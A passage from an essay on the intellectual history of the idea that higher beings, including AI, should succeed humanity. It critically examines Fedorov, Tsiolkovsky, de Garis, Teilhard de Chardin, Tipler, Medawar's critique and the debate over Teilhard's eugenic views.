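Sorgner noticed that the transhumanists he had read did not explain why anyone should want posthumans to exist. He suggested that the posthuman could give meaning to the life of someone who says, "I wish to be the ancestor of a posthuman," just as Nietzsche's overman gives meaning to the lives of people who no longer believe in heaven. This comes close to welcoming succession, because ancestors do not live to share the future they prepare. In a passage that Merlo quotes, Zarathustra says that whoever has a goal and an heir will want to die at the right time for both. An engineer who regarded an AI as his heir could easily adopt this view.

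More and Bostrom, however, are mostly thinking of people who change and go on living. More describes new technologies as means of "becoming who we are". If a machine surpasses a woman who has not changed, she has not overcome herself, just as a runner doesn't get faster when somebody else breaks her record. A good argument for improving oneself therefore does not support being replaced by something better.

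The engineer might answer that he overcomes himself by giving up his place to something greater. That could be true of him, but his neighbours would also lose their places without having chosen to, and Zarathustra praises a death that comes "because I want it". Nietzsche gave little weight to the wishes of ordinary people, so a strict Nietzschean might be willing to sacrifice the neighbours for a higher being. The Nietzschean would first have to show that the machine was higher by Nietzsche's standard, which requires more than intelligence. The participants in this dispute have not tried to show that, since they were arguing mainly about enhanced people and their descendants.

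Mill, whom Bostrom prefers to Nietzsche as an ancestor of transhumanism, offers humanity less protection than one might expect. The Transhumanist Declaration, a founding document of Bostrom's association, supports the well-being of all sentient beings, including "artificial intellects". That gives conscious machines a moral claim without taking away ours. But if only the total amount of well-being mattered, and machines could produce more of it than people from the same resources, replacing us would count as an improvement, whatever we wanted. Mill's defence of individual liberty conflicts with that conclusion, but someone who kept only his concern for total happiness could reach it without drawing on Nietzsche.

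## Russian cosmism and its two answers to replacement

Konstantin Tsiolkovsky (1857–1935), the Russian schoolteacher who worked out the mathematics of space travel by rocket, thought that happier beings should replace less happy ones. He believed that advanced civilisations painlessly exterminate primitive life on other planets and settle there, and he approved. Nikolai Fedorov (1829–1903), a Moscow librarian, objected even to children taking the place of their parents. Writers now call both men Russian cosmists because both thought humanity had a task in the cosmos.

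### Fedorov's common task

Fedorov was the illegitimate son of a prince and a peasant woman. Young (2013), in *Russian Thought Lecture 9*, calls him the most extraordinary example of Russian utopian thinking. He published nothing under his own name, though Tolstoy and Dostoevsky knew and admired some of his ideas. The historian Asif Siddiqi, in his chapter of Betts and Smith (2016), *Science, Religion and Communism in Cold War Europe*, writes that two disciples printed 480 copies of *The Philosophy of the Common Task* after Fedorov's death and gave them away.

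Fedorov's common task is to bring back to life everyone who has ever died. He meant this literally and expected people to do it with science. Dobieszewski points out that Russian has two similar words for resurrection, *voskresenie* and *voskreshenie*, and that Fedorov chose *voskreshenie*, which means raising the dead as an act someone performs. God would accomplish it through human beings. In *The Question of Brotherhood, or Kinship*, Fedorov proposed to turn the dogma of resurrection into a commandment, a duty that children owe to their parents and ancestors. He thought this would end the quarrel between believers and doubters, since both could do the work. The historian of philosophy Vasily Zenkovsky, in *N. F. Fedorov*, granted that the inspiration was truly Christian but thought Fedorov's faith in science had carried him beyond Christian principles.

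Fedorov's project would begin with the weather. *Out of the Cemetery of the Earth, a Resurrective Commons* (Chepurin and Dubilet, 2023) connects it with the droughts and famines of the late nineteenth century, which Fedorov saw as nature killing people while scientists served industry and war. He wanted schools and museums to move to the cemeteries, so that everyone would study death among the dead. Later, people would learn to steer the Earth like a ship. They would travel to other worlds to collect the scattered particles of dead bodies, reassemble the bodies, and settle the returning generations on other planets because the Earth would be too small for them. There would be no more deaths or births.

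Fedorov hated the idea of progress. As Chepurin and Dubilet explain, he thought it makes sons the judges of their fathers. (He usually wrote of fathers and sons, but he meant everyone.) In his view, a generation that believes in progress considers itself superior to earlier generations, enjoys what they built, and accepts their deaths as necessary. It can expect the same treatment from its own children. He wrote that "progress is true hell" and that the truly human task is to rescue its victims.

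Fedorov also thought that believers in progress had taken the idea from evolution. In his view, the young in nature push out the old without meaning to, and people who make this a principle become tools of a blind force. T. H. Huxley also wanted people to resist this force, but Fedorov wanted to reverse past deaths as well.

The encyclopedia entry *Fëdorov, Nikolai Fëdorovich (1829–1903)* describes Fedorov's complaint that technology improves machines but leaves human beings as vulnerable as ever. He wanted "organic progress", in which people would transform their own bodies until they could fly without any machine. Siddiqi notes that the resurrected might not look human. Beings of a different kind might therefore take our place one day, but they would be the same persons, including everyone who had died.

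This makes Fedorov an unusually thorough opponent of succession. When Sutton and Moravec compare AIs to children, they assume that parents should eventually give way to their children. Most critics accept that assumption but deny that machines are our children, whereas Fedorov would have rejected the assumption itself.

### What the living owe the dead

Fedorov held that children received life from their parents and have a duty to give it back to them, as Mikhail Epstein explains in Filosofia's *Cosmism* (2021). One objection is that nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. Fedorov could answer that people have hardly begun to study death and so have a duty at least to find out whether it can be reversed. That is reasonable while the research is cheap or also helps the living, as preventing famine would, but less so once people have to choose between building a hospital and sending an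 expedition to look for their ancestors' dust.

Atoms pass from the soil into plants and from plants into people, so two of the dead may have an equal claim to the same carbon. If only the arrangement of the atoms matters, any carbon will do and the expedition to recover the dust is pointless. The scientists would instead need a record of the arrangement, which decay usually destroys. Even if they had the record, they could build two copies of the same man, and at most one of them could be him. A single copy might also be only a very good likeness. In that case Fedorov's sons would have replaced their fathers, which is what he wanted to prevent.

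The objection that nobody can owe the dead anything because they no longer exist is weaker against Fedorov than against people who merely tend graves. If resurrection worked, the dead would be there to enjoy it. Anyone who thinks a doctor should revive a patient whose heart has stopped already accepts a small part of Fedorov's view.

The size of the debt is harder to defend. Children did not ask to be born, and an unrequested gift usually calls for gratitude rather than full repayment. Some parents were cruel, and some of the dead were glad to die. Fedorov still required everyone to take part and meant to resurrect all the dead, which is why Siddiqi finds the project distinctly totalitarian. Fedorov said that a society that needs surveillance, coercion and punishment has not grown up, so he presumably expected people to join willingly, but he left no room for those who didn't.

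Fedorov's plan would also mean that future children are never born. Merely possible people perhaps cannot complain about this, but many living people want children and would give up a great deal for ancestors they never met. Kulveit opposes successionism because people want their children to inherit the future. Fedorov objected to replacement much more broadly, including the replacement of parents by their children, and few parents would agree with him.

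Part of his argument holds even without resurrection. If one generation suffers so that a later one can flourish, the later generation's happiness does not compensate those who suffered, because they get none of it. The same is true if the later generation consists of machines. Someone may still think the suffering worthwhile, but would have to admit that the people who suffer are not the ones who benefit.

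### Biocosmists and designed bodies

A group of artists and anarchists who called themselves Biocosmists took up the fight against death around 1920. When Lenin died in 1924, they announced that they would start working to resurrect him. One of them, Alexander Svyatogor, wrote an essay with a Fedorovian title, *The Doctrine of the Fathers and Anarchism-Biocosmism*, but its fathers are the founders of anarchism. Svyatogor questions their authority and complains that their followers treat their commandments as infallible.

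Valerian Muravyov (1885–1930), a follower of Fedorov, was more interested in redesigning people. An essay on cosmist aesthetics in the art journal e-flux quotes his hope for new bodies that would live on light and move at great speed without vehicles. He also wanted people to replace "unconscious birth" by creating new human beings in groups, as an orchestra creates a symphony. This brought him closer than Fedorov to the idea of a manufactured successor, though he expected the successor to be alive and to embody a human ideal.

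### Tsiolkovsky's reasoning

Tsiolkovsky published sixty-eight philosophical works in his lifetime, many of them pamphlets he paid for himself. He summarised his system in *The Cosmic Philosophy*, written in May 1935, a few months before his death. A Soviet magazine first printed it in 1981.

His argument starts from the belief that all matter can feel. In *Theorems of Life (As an Addendum and Clarification on Monism)*, he calls the atom the simplest spirit and an animal a combination of such spirits, which breaks up when the animal dies. He holds that a spirit's richness depends on its mass and organisation, so an atom has almost no inner life in a stone but shares in a rich one in a brain.

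Next, he argues that atoms circulate. The matter in our bodies was once in the Sun, yet it came to life. Given endless time, every piece of matter will be part of a living creature again and again. Billions of years may pass between lives, but the atom will not notice them, since "the dead have no time". It therefore experiences its lives as one life that never ends, although it remembers none of them.

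If this is right, the worst that can happen to an atom is to become part of a creature that suffers. Every atom would benefit if no such creatures existed, and since we are made of atoms, so would we. Tsiolkovsky called this rational egoism. A man who cares about himself will want the universe to contain only happy beings, because his atoms will later become part of some of them.

Tsiolkovsky thought that this had largely happened already. He reasoned that many planets are billions of years older than the Earth, so their inhabitants must long ago have mastered space travel. They remember their own painful evolution and want to spare others from it. When they find a planet with primitive animals, they destroy the animals with as little suffering as possible and bring in "their perfect breed". He defended this as less cruel than leaving the animals to kill one another for millions of years,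 since the visitors end the misery in a few years or even days.

Tsiolkovsky asked why nobody has done this to us. He answered that even a perfect universe partly decays and needs fresh stock, so the inhabitants of advanced planets leave a few promising worlds alone to see what they produce. In his view, the Earth suffers because what it produces may turn out to be exceptional.

Tsiolkovsky thought people on Earth would meanwhile have to improve themselves. He predicted that in a billion years nothing as imperfect as today's plants, animals or humans would be left on Earth. In *Citizens of the Universe*, he proposed that "reproduction of the imperfect should be stopped", which he thought would be very easy. Siddiqi quotes a 1918 essay in which Tsiolkovsky wrote that the good of every atom, "even the atom of a Papuan", requires the extinction of what he called the lowest races. Those who remained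 would evolve into an immortal species that lived on sunlight in open space, under presidents chosen for their excellence. Eventually they would become a kind of radiation.

### Why the killing looks kind

Tsiolkovsky's conclusion depends mainly on treating atoms, rather than people or animals, as the beings whose welfare counts. Painlessly killing a contented rabbit normally deprives it of the rest of its life. On his view, the rabbit was only a temporary arrangement of atoms, which lose nothing if they next become part of something happier. This allowed him to tell the victims that they would benefit too. A utilitarian who cares only about total happiness can also defend replacing the rabbit, but has to admit that the rabbit is worse off.

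But an atom in a happy brain need not be happy, just as a letter in a funny joke need not be funny. Tsiolkovsky would reply that every particle feels. Yet in his own theorems, the richness of feeling depends on how a whole combination is organised, which suggests that the joy belongs to the combination. If so, the joy ends when the combination breaks up, and an atom carries none of it into its next life. No memory carries over either, so the rabbit's only connection with the later perfect being is some shared carbon.

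He also assumed that the advanced beings can tell which lives are not worth continuing. He thought he could tell too, and his ranking of races shows how badly someone can misjudge this while sincerely wishing every atom in the universe well.

The exemption for the Earth is also a problem. If a young planet may produce something better than the old ones have, the visitors risk destroying something valuable wherever they intervene, unless they can recognise promise in creatures that have barely begun to evolve. Tsiolkovsky also reassures the reader that the remaining suffering is like a speck of dust on a snow-white field. But if a whole planet's suffering is too small to matter, it cannot be a strong reason for exterminating its animals.

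Tsiolkovsky recorded his own doubts at the end of *The Cosmic Philosophy*. On his theory, those who start imperialist wars can expect the same bliss as Galileo. He found this unpleasant, and wondered whether belief in punishment after death might be useful, though science could not confirm it. He also wondered whether dead relatives can help us, and decided that they would have forgotten us, since kinship "has no meaning beyond the grave". Fedorov had built his whole philosophy on the opposite belief, and wanted to bring particular people back from the scattered dust that Tsiolkovsky saw as raw material for better beings.

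Tsiolkovsky therefore held three of the four claims: that perfected beings replace imperfect ones, rank above them and deserve a welcome. He did not hold the fourth, about machinery, since his successors are living creatures who breed, and on Earth they would be descendants of present people. But the principle he used to justify exterminating animals on other planets does not exempt humans, who are safe in his account only as long as they show promise.

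### How two opponents came to share a label

Neither man called himself a cosmist. Siddiqi traces the expression "Russian cosmism" to about 1970, when it probably first appeared in print in an encyclopedia article on the geochemist Vladimir Vernadsky. Later in the decade the scholar Svetlana Semenova and others adopted it for Fedorov's ideas, and by the 1990s admirers had assembled a school of cosmists. The essay in e-flux divides the school into scientists and religious philosophers and gives Tsiolkovsky a special place in it. *Russian Cosmism*, an anthology listed by Penguin Random House, includes Fedorov, Svyatogor, Muravyov and Tsiolkovsky. Epstein suggests that the first monument of cosmism may be a collection of folk verses from around 1500. Skinner's warning against finding modern doctrines in old texts applies here.

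The link between Fedorov and Tsiolkovsky rests largely on one sentence in Tsiolkovsky's autobiography, published after his death, which says that he met Fedorov as a teenager in the 1870s at the Moscow library where Fedorov worked. Siddiqi checked the handwritten original and found that Tsiolkovsky had written only that he noticed one of the librarians. Tsiolkovsky never mentioned Fedorov anywhere else, and his family said that he learned of Fedorov's philosophy from magazines as an adult. He credited Jules Verne for the idea of using rockets in space. The German historian Michael Hagemeister traced many of Tsiolkovsky's ideas about matter and consciousness to the German writers Gustav Fechner and Ernst Haeckel, whose books Tsiolkovsky owned. This evidence makes it hard to accept Epstein's statement that Tsiolkovsky considered himself Fedorov's disciple.

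Some popular accounts wrongly imply that Fedorov's ideas led to Sputnik. The engineers who built the Soviet rockets remembered reading Tsiolkovsky's technical work and popular science books. Siddiqi reports that hundreds of memoirs from the 1990s contain no hint of a mystical motive, even though many of them are harshly critical of the Soviet state.

Cosmism was assembled as a tradition late, but the Izborsky Club, a conservative Russian think tank, promotes it as a national ideology (Faure 2021, in The Conversation). The club was founded in 2012 and is funded partly by the presidential administration. A November 2020 issue of its journal set cosmism against Western transhumanism, which the club considers the heir of evolutionary progressivism and associates with Musk. The club believes Western transhumanists want to free the individual from human nature by merging people with machines, while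 cosmists seek to make humanity more spiritual and take the biblical promise of resurrection literally. It calls its own programme "technocratic traditionalism".

Fedorov rejected evolutionary progressivism, so the club has a point about him, but Tsiolkovsky was as committed an evolutionary progressivist as anyone in this history. The club's nationalism also fits poorly with Fedorov's view that the common task belonged to everyone, including the dead of every nation.

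There is little sign that transhumanism came from Russian cosmism. In *The Philosophy of Russian Cosmism as a Theoretical Basis of the Modern Transhumanist Movement* (2022, in Russian), Arseny Krasnikov found that the best-known transhumanist texts do not name cosmism as a source. Both movements want control over evolution and much longer lives. But Krasnikov thinks the cosmists aimed at a finished ideal world, whereas transhumanists expect improvement to go on indefinitely. He also notes that transhumanists distance themselves from eugenics, while the cosmists never disowned the exterminations Tsiolkovsky proposed.

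### De Garis, Goertzel and the borrowed name

The AI researcher Hugo de Garis gave the word "Cosmist" another meaning. He was using it by August 1997, when the programmer Hal Finney summarised an interview with him for a mailing list. In *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*, Finney (1997) described Cosmists as people who favour building superintelligent machines, "which are arguably our replacements". Their opponents, the Terrans, want to stop them. De Garis's later paper, *The Artilect War*, adds the Cyborgs, who hope to become such machines themselves, and predicts a war late in this century that will kill billions of people.

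De Garis calls the machines artilects, short for "artificial intellects". He estimates that the human brain performs about 10¹⁶ elementary operations a second, and that a hand-held device storing one bit per atom could perform 10⁴⁰, a trillion trillion times as many. He admits that speed alone does not make a machine intelligent, but expects brain science to supply the rest. His Cosmists think that humanity's destiny is to be a "stepping stone" to a higher form of being, and they will build artilects even though these might decide to exterminate us. They hold all four claims, though they accept our extinction as a risk and do not seek it.

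Their main argument is that people live for some eighty years in a universe billions of years old, so human concerns look pathetic beside what an artilect could do. But the size of the universe doesn't change how much a toothache hurts, and an artilect the size of an asteroid would also be tiny beside a galaxy. De Garis also says building artilects is inevitable because striving is part of human nature. Yet when he asks his audiences to vote on whether to build them despite the danger, they usually split about evenly, so human nature seems compatible with either answer. He describes himself as highly ambivalent.

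De Garis says he formed the name "Cosmist" from "cosmos", and his paper mentions no Russian thinker. His Cosmists resemble Tsiolkovsky in their readiness to let a higher being take over, but there is no evidence that he got this from Tsiolkovsky. He took nothing from Fedorov, who accused believers in progress of doing on a smaller scale what a Cosmist does by risking everyone's life to create something greater.

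Ben Goertzel, another AI researcher, knew about the Russian cosmists when he published *A Cosmist Manifesto* in 2010. His cosmism is a practical philosophy of joy, growth and choice, with room for both people who want to remain human and those who grow into new kinds of mind. The book includes ten "Cosmist convictions", written mostly by the Italian futurist Giulio Prisco, and one of them is that science will eventually resurrect the dead by copying them into the future. Fedorov also wanted to resurrect the dead, but he thought the living had no right to any future that left the dead behind, whereas Goertzel and Prisco present resurrection as one of many marvels that advanced technology may bring.

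## Teilhard de Chardin's noosphere and Omega Point

Pierre Teilhard de Chardin (1881–1955), a French Jesuit and palaeontologist, believed as Tsiolkovsky did that every particle of matter has a trace of inner life. But unlike Tsiolkovsky, who cared about atoms rather than particular people, Teilhard expected evolution to end in a union that would preserve every individual mind, which he called the Omega Point. The Church authorities would not let him publish his main works, so *The Phenomenon of Man*, which he wrote around 1940, came out in French only in 1955, after his death, and in English in 1959.

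### Complexity and consciousness

Teilhard started from a pattern in the history of matter. Particles formed atoms, atoms formed molecules, molecules formed cells, and cells formed organisms, some of which think. He held that matter becomes more conscious as it becomes more complex, and that the two changes are sides of one process. In his view, everything has an outside, which physicists study, and an inside, its consciousness, which is extremely faint in a molecule and vivid in a person.

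To explain why complexity rises, Teilhard divided energy into two kinds. Tangential energy, the ordinary kind, links a thing to others at its own level. Radial energy draws it towards greater complexity and a stronger centre. A centre is roughly what makes a cell a single thing, unlike a sand dune, which is just a heap of many grains.

Teilhard thought that a gradual rise can produce a sudden change, as when water warms and then boils. He believed that life began at one such threshold and thought at another. He called the second "reflection" because consciousness there turns back on itself. In his account, animals know things, but humans also know that they know them, and can therefore plan, choose and foresee their own deaths.

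The French philosopher Henri Bergson was an important source for Teilhard, who eagerly read his *Creative Evolution* (1907) as a theology student in England. The book described life as an impulse, the *élan vital*, that works its way through matter. Bergson compared life to a shell bursting into fragments that burst again, so its branches move ever further apart. Teilhard accepted this for plants and animals but thought that humanity had reversed the process and its branches were converging.

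### The layer of thought

He explained the reversal in his 1947 essay *The Formation of the Noosphere*. Other successful groups of animals split into new species, but people talk, trade, migrate and intermarry, so the branches of humanity fold back towards one another until they cover the planet. The result is the noosphere, a layer of thinking beings and their products on top of the layer of living things.

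The biologist Jean Rostand pointed out that centuries of progress have left our bodies unchanged, and that a baby is as helpless now as it was a hundred thousand years ago. Teilhard replied that human inheritance now runs mainly through language, schools, libraries and laws, and that separating a child from these would mutilate the child. This part of his theory stands up well and doesn't depend on radial energy.

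The Russian geochemist Vladimir Vernadsky, who lectured in Paris in the 1920s, took the word "noosphere" from Édouard Le Roy, a follower of Bergson who had developed the idea with Teilhard. Vernadsky's noosphere is more material than Teilhard's. In an article published in 1945, he described humanity as a geological force that was changing the chemistry of the planet, for example by producing pure aluminium, which hardly occurs in nature. Researchers can measure such changes. He admitted that he was puzzled how thought could alter matter, since thought is not a form of energy, whereas Teilhard had simply called it a form of energy. Vernadsky's theory also has no final state like the Omega Point.

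### Machines in a shared brain

Teilhard agreed with Le Roy that people owe their success to keeping tools separate from their bodies. A mole's paws have become spades, so it has to dig, whereas a gardener can put her spade down. Butler had made much the same argument in 1865. Teilhard credits Le Roy and the engineer Jacques Lafitte but does not mention Butler, so the similarity alone does not show that Butler influenced him.

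Teilhard also thought that tools, once separate from us, acquire "a kind of autonomous vitality". In his view, no machine has an isolated inventor any more, because each machine depends on all the others, and together they are forming a single mechanism around the Earth. The fictional author in Butler's *Erewhon* had seen the same interdependence and feared that machines would become a rival kingdom, but for Teilhard human thought remains at the core of the mechanism.

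Teilhard was one of the first theologians to take computers seriously. In 1947 he wrote that "astonishing electronic computers" relieve our brains of tedious work and, by speeding up thought, prepare the way for a revolution in research, while radio and television link people in a common awareness. He concluded that the noosphere is "a stupendous thinking machine", but pointed out that, unlike the cells of a brain, every member of this collective brain is a thinking person. In his account, computers make the members faster and connect them better but are not members themselves, so the noosphere is not a machine successor. He added that no superhuman centre of consciousness had yet appeared on Earth.

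Teilhard thought economists were wrong to be horrified that machines had put tens of millions of people out of work. He argued that machines free people for research, which he expected to become humanity's main occupation, just as automatic digestion frees an animal's brain for other things. Pushing the unemployed back into the machine would be "a biological absurdity". But people who lose their jobs don't automatically become researchers, and they need support in the meantime. Teilhard also assumed that people would still do the research. If machines took that over too, he would have had to explain what people were now free to do. He might have answered "love", which mattered more to him than research.

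### Why Omega keeps everyone

Teilhard expected the pressure of a growing population on a limited planet to draw people together, first economically and then emotionally. He thought the two great political blocs of 1947 would eventually merge, and that people would use their knowledge of atoms, hormones and heredity to take charge of their own evolution. After perhaps several million years, humanity would be centred on a single point.

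At that stage it would have nothing left to unite with, and the stars would be running down. Teilhard argued that people could not go on working if they believed all their labour would come to nothing. He concluded that consciousness must break out of time and space towards a centre that preserves "everything that is irreplaceable and incommunicable in the world".

This is the weakest step in the system. Perhaps people do need to believe that something lasts, but needing to believe it does not make it true. Many people also work hard for their grandchildren without expecting anything to last for ever. Teilhard's confidence also came from his faith. *The Cosmo-Mystic* documents from his essays that he identified Omega with Christ. He believed that Omega already exists and draws the world towards itself. A Christian may accept the conclusion on that ground, but it then rests on faith rather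 than on evidence from evolution.

Omega is a union of persons. In a passage quoted in iPub Global Connection's *The Human Phenomenon*, Teilhard defined it as a grouping in which the whole and its members become as personal as possible, "simultaneously and without merging". He compared this to a good team or a pair of lovers, who become more themselves through each other, and warned that people who mesh like gears become mechanical. The comparison with lovers fits consent less well, since lovers can leave, whereas Teilhard said that humanity is moving towards Omega "both freely and ineluctably". In *The Phenomenon of Man*, though, he allowed that part of humanity might refuse at the end.

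Teilhard held two of the four claims, ranking and welcome, but not the claim about machinery. Whether he held the replacement claim depends on whether humanity's departure from matter counts as replacement, though the same persons would go on, including those who had died long before. Like Fedorov, he could not accept a future that excluded the dead.

To turn Teilhard's system into an argument for replacement by machines, one would first have to count machines as thinking centres. His law of complexity-consciousness makes this easy, because it implies that a sufficiently complex and centred machine should be conscious. One would also have to drop the requirement that Omega contain human persons, caring only about the amount of thought, and remove the God who already exists and preserves each person. That would leave only the belief that complexity rises and that this is good, which Spencer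 held long before Teilhard.

### Tipler's computer at the end of time

The American physicist Frank Tipler made most of these changes in *The Physics of Immortality* (1994), which takes the name "Omega Point" from Teilhard. Tipler defined life as information processing, so he counted a computer running a suitable program as alive. He assumed the universe will eventually stop expanding and collapse. By then, self-copying machines would have spread throughout space and could steer the collapse, making space shrink faster in some directions than in others. This would create temperature differences, from which the machines could draw more and more energy as the end approached.

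The collapse takes a finite time, but Tipler thought that the machines could fit endless thought into it by speeding up. Suppose one thought takes half of the last second, the next takes half of what is left, and so on. Since

½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1,

infinitely many thoughts fit into the second, and the machines never experience a last one. Tipler identified this limit with God. With unlimited computing power, it could run an exact simulation of everyone who has ever lived, and he expected that it would.

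Tipler held all four claims and accepted human extinction as a necessary part of endless progress. Yet even he promised that future machines would bring us back as simulations, though this promise is much less secure than Teilhard's. Teilhard's Omega consists of persons and could not exist without them, whereas Tipler's machines would reach the end with the same computing power whether or not they simulated any humans. Tipler gave reasons to expect the machines to be kind, but his promise depends entirely on those reasons, and a simulation might be only a good likeness of the dead person. If one keeps his physics but drops the promise, machines simply replace humans.

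In 1998 astronomers reported that the expansion of the universe is speeding up, which makes the collapse that Tipler's theory requires unlikely. Tipler answered that life will one day stop the acceleration, but few cosmologists have agreed.

### Medawar's review and the replies

Towers reports in *Teilhard de Chardin* that several critics chose the English translation of *The Phenomenon of Man* as their book of the year, and that a Sunday Times contributor thought it might be the book of the century. Julian Huxley, who wrote the introduction, praised Teilhard for bringing together matter and mind, past and future, and unity and variety, though he could not follow him in reconciling evolution with the supernatural parts of Christianity.

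Peter Medawar, a British biologist who had just won a Nobel Prize, reviewed the book harshly in the philosophy journal Mind in January 1961 (reprinted in Athenaeum Review). He called most of it nonsense, and wrote that Teilhard could be excused of dishonesty only because he had taken great pains to deceive himself before deceiving others.

Medawar's most damaging charge is that Teilhard cheats with words. Teilhard asked readers to take the book purely as a scientific treatise, but he used "energy", "force" and "dimension" as metaphors while relying on the authority of their exact meanings. He described consciousness as a form of energy, a dimension and something made of particles. Medawar was right, because physicists can convert heat into motion and check that no energy has been lost, but nobody can do this with radial energy, so calling it energy explains nothing.

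Teilhard also assumed that nothing in evolution is wholly new. He inferred that molecules must be faintly conscious, and even that the attraction between atoms must be a rudimentary form of love. Medawar thought that stating this argument was enough to discredit it, but it deserves a fuller answer because some serious philosophers also doubt that feeling could arise from matter that has none. One reply is that combination often produces new properties, such as the wetness of water, which no single molecule has. Those philosophers would answer that the behaviour of molecules explains wetness but not feeling. The dispute about consciousness remains open, but it gives no reason to think that the attraction between atoms is a form of love.

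Medawar next attacked Teilhard's claim that the growth of brains proves evolution has a direction. Teilhard set plants aside because they have no nerves, was vague about insects, and concentrated on primates. As Medawar put it, Teilhard found the trend in every line of evolution except those in which it does not occur. Selecting animals this way could make other traits, such as trunks, look like the direction of evolution too.

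Medawar suggested, as a charitable reading of Teilhard, that evolution sometimes increases order, or the amount of information in an organism's genes. A fertilised human egg, for example, carries richer instructions than a bacterium. He also thought it possible that genetic material tends to produce variants more elaborate than circumstances require, which would give evolution some upward bias. But information is not consciousness, and Medawar accused Teilhard and Huxley of wrongly supposing that a rise in order within living things breaks the second law of thermodynamics.

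Morowitz, Schmitz-Moormann and Salmon later defended the two energies in the journal Zygon by appealing to Gibbs free energy, the energy available for useful work at constant temperature and pressure. Its formula is

*G* = *H* − *TS*,

where *H* is heat content, *T* is temperature and *S* is entropy, a measure of disorder. Since entropy is closely related to missing information, they argued that *G* contains a part concerned with heat and a part concerned with mind or knowledge, and that this vindicates Teilhard's intuition. But the formula also covers water in a freezer, which becomes more orderly as it turns to ice and presumably no more conscious. They recovered the link with information that Medawar had already granted, and still lacked the link with consciousness.

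Medawar's last objection is to Omega itself. Even if consciousness has been rising, it need not culminate in a supreme consciousness, any more than a growing child must reach a supreme height. To explain how individuals survive their absorption, Teilhard says that love joins them centre to centre, which reminded Medawar of the adventure-serial line "with one bound Jack was free". The comparison is fair, because Teilhard describes what a union without loss of individuality would have to be like but never shows that one is possible.

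The rest of the review is about Teilhard's admirers, whom Medawar considered educated beyond their capacity for analytical thought. This has no bearing on whether Teilhard was right. Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, had written a gentler review in 1960, excerpted in Club Troppo's *Michael Polanyi in 1960 on Teilhard de Chardin on evolution* (2023). He found many luminous passages, but thought that a book must have avoided the decisive issues if people with opposite views could read it with equal enthusiasm.

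Theologians have mostly defended Teilhard by putting less weight on his physics. John Haught of Georgetown University, writing in Commonweal in 2019, summarised his thought in four principles: creation is unfinished, to create is to unite, true union makes its members more distinct, and the world depends on its future. Medawar's arguments do little to refute these principles as articles of faith, but this defence means giving up Omega as the scientific forecast Teilhard wanted it to be.

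### Race and eugenics

Haught was replying to *Dangerous Tendencies of Cosmic Theology*, in which the theologian John Slattery (2017) charged that Teilhard supported racist eugenic practices from the 1920s until his death, praised the possibilities of Nazi experiments, and built his cosmic theology on these ideas. In 1929, while working in China, Teilhard asked whether the Chinese have "the same human value as the whites". Elsewhere he asked how far society should go in hospitals to save "what is so often no more than one of life's rejects", and whether developing the strong should take precedence over preserving the weak. On controlling human heredity, he wrote that "we must try everything".

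Haught answered that Slattery had picked eight passages from an enormous body of work, and that most of them are questions. He argued that Teilhard saw fascism as a perversion of union because it makes people uniform, and that Teilhard, in writing about his invalid sister, gave suffering people an important place in the world. In *Teilhard's Legacy Can't Be Reduced to Racism*, published in Religion Dispatches, Joshua Canzona agreed that the passages are troubling but rejected Slattery's method and conclusions.

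Slattery then searched about 247 texts in English translation, more than 1.5 million words, for terms such as "race", "savage" and "eugenics", and read the surrounding paragraphs. In *The Extent and Impact of Racism and Eugenics in the Writings*, Slattery (2024) admitted that he had got the timeline wrong and had failed to distinguish kinds of racism. He now found that Teilhard was paternalistic towards non-Europeans all his life but disliked racial hatred, that his anthropology was racist by the 1920s, and that he was firmly committed to eugenics from the late 1930s. In one early letter, for example, Teilhard pitied black Americans because white people shunned them, but added that the shunning seemed not completely without reason.

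The larger search mostly refutes the complaint about eight quotations. Haught's point about questions is unconvincing, because "we must try everything" is not a question, and by repeatedly asking whether the weak are worth saving, Teilhard at least considered that they might not be. Haught is more convincing on the theology. If union makes each person more distinct, then nobody is a reject, and Teilhard's remarks contradict his own principle. But the principle protects people in the final union, and Teilhard still wondered how much care some of them deserved before then.

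### The Church's warning and the arrival of AI

In 1962 the Holy Office, the Vatican department responsible for doctrine, issued a formal warning that Teilhard's works "abound in such ambiguities, and indeed even serious errors, as to offend Catholic doctrine". The Vatican reaffirmed the warning in 1981, but later popes have praised him. In a 2009 homily quoted in Religion Dispatches' *Pierre Teilhard de Chardin's Legacy of Eugenics and Racism Can't Be Ignored*, Benedict XVI spoke of Teilhard's "great vision" of the cosmos as a living host, the consecrated bread of the Mass. In 2017 members of the Vatican's culture council asked Pope Francis to lift the warning. Francis never did, though he called Teilhard "often misunderstood" in 2023.

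According to the National Catholic Register's *Teilhard de Chardin's Ideas Find Resonance Inside the Vatican*, the Vatican's newspaper and publishing house marked the seventieth anniversary of Teilhard's death in 2025 so warmly that it amounted to a rehabilitation. The Register disapproves, and devotes much of the article to Catholic critics who thought Teilhard had dissolved the individual soul into a cosmic process, although he said Omega would not do this.

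Catholic writers have since brought Teilhard into the debate about AI. In 2026, Pope Leo published *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical on AI. The Franciscan sister and theologian Ilia Delio summed up its answer to what being human now means as "remain", and objected that this answer is too small. Her column, *Teilhard de Chardin points to what Pope Leo missed in 'Magnifica Humanitas'*, contrasts it with Teilhard's view of humanity as unfinished. The Jesuit Paolo Gamberini, by contrast, used Teilhard to interpret the encyclical, in an essay listed by Redes Cristianas' *Teilhard de Chardin y la Magnífica Humanitas*.

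Delio refuses to have humans remain as they are, but this does not commit her to their being replaced. In *The Second Fire*, Delio (2026) describes sitting by the sea and feeling that water, sand and self belonged to one presence while "nothing dissolved into a vague oneness". She takes from Teilhard's late memoir the idea that spirit appears in matter and does not leave it behind. Teilhard's 1947 essay is harder to reconcile with this idea because it ends with consciousness breaking out of the material world altogether.

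## Successors made by science, from Renan to Bernal

Teilhard expected people to take charge of their own evolution one day, though he relied on God to complete it. Other writers left God out and gave the whole job to scientists. Unlike a being that evolves unplanned, a higher being made on purpose has makers who choose what it will be like and who will benefit from it. As early as 1871, the French historian of religion Ernest Renan (1823–1892) imagined a factory for such beings.

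### Renan's factory of gods

Renan wrote the three dialogues in *Dialogues et fragments philosophiques* (1876) at Versailles in May 1871. He had left Paris during the Commune, the revolutionary government that held the city that spring. In the third dialogue, "Dreams", a philosopher named Théoctiste says that the universe is working towards a consciousness higher than humanity's, which might belong to everyone, to a few, or to a single being. He rules out the first possibility because he thinks most brains resist difficult truths, and he finds the second easiest to imagine. The few would be scientists who rule by terror, with weapons that only they can operate and that could destroy the planet.

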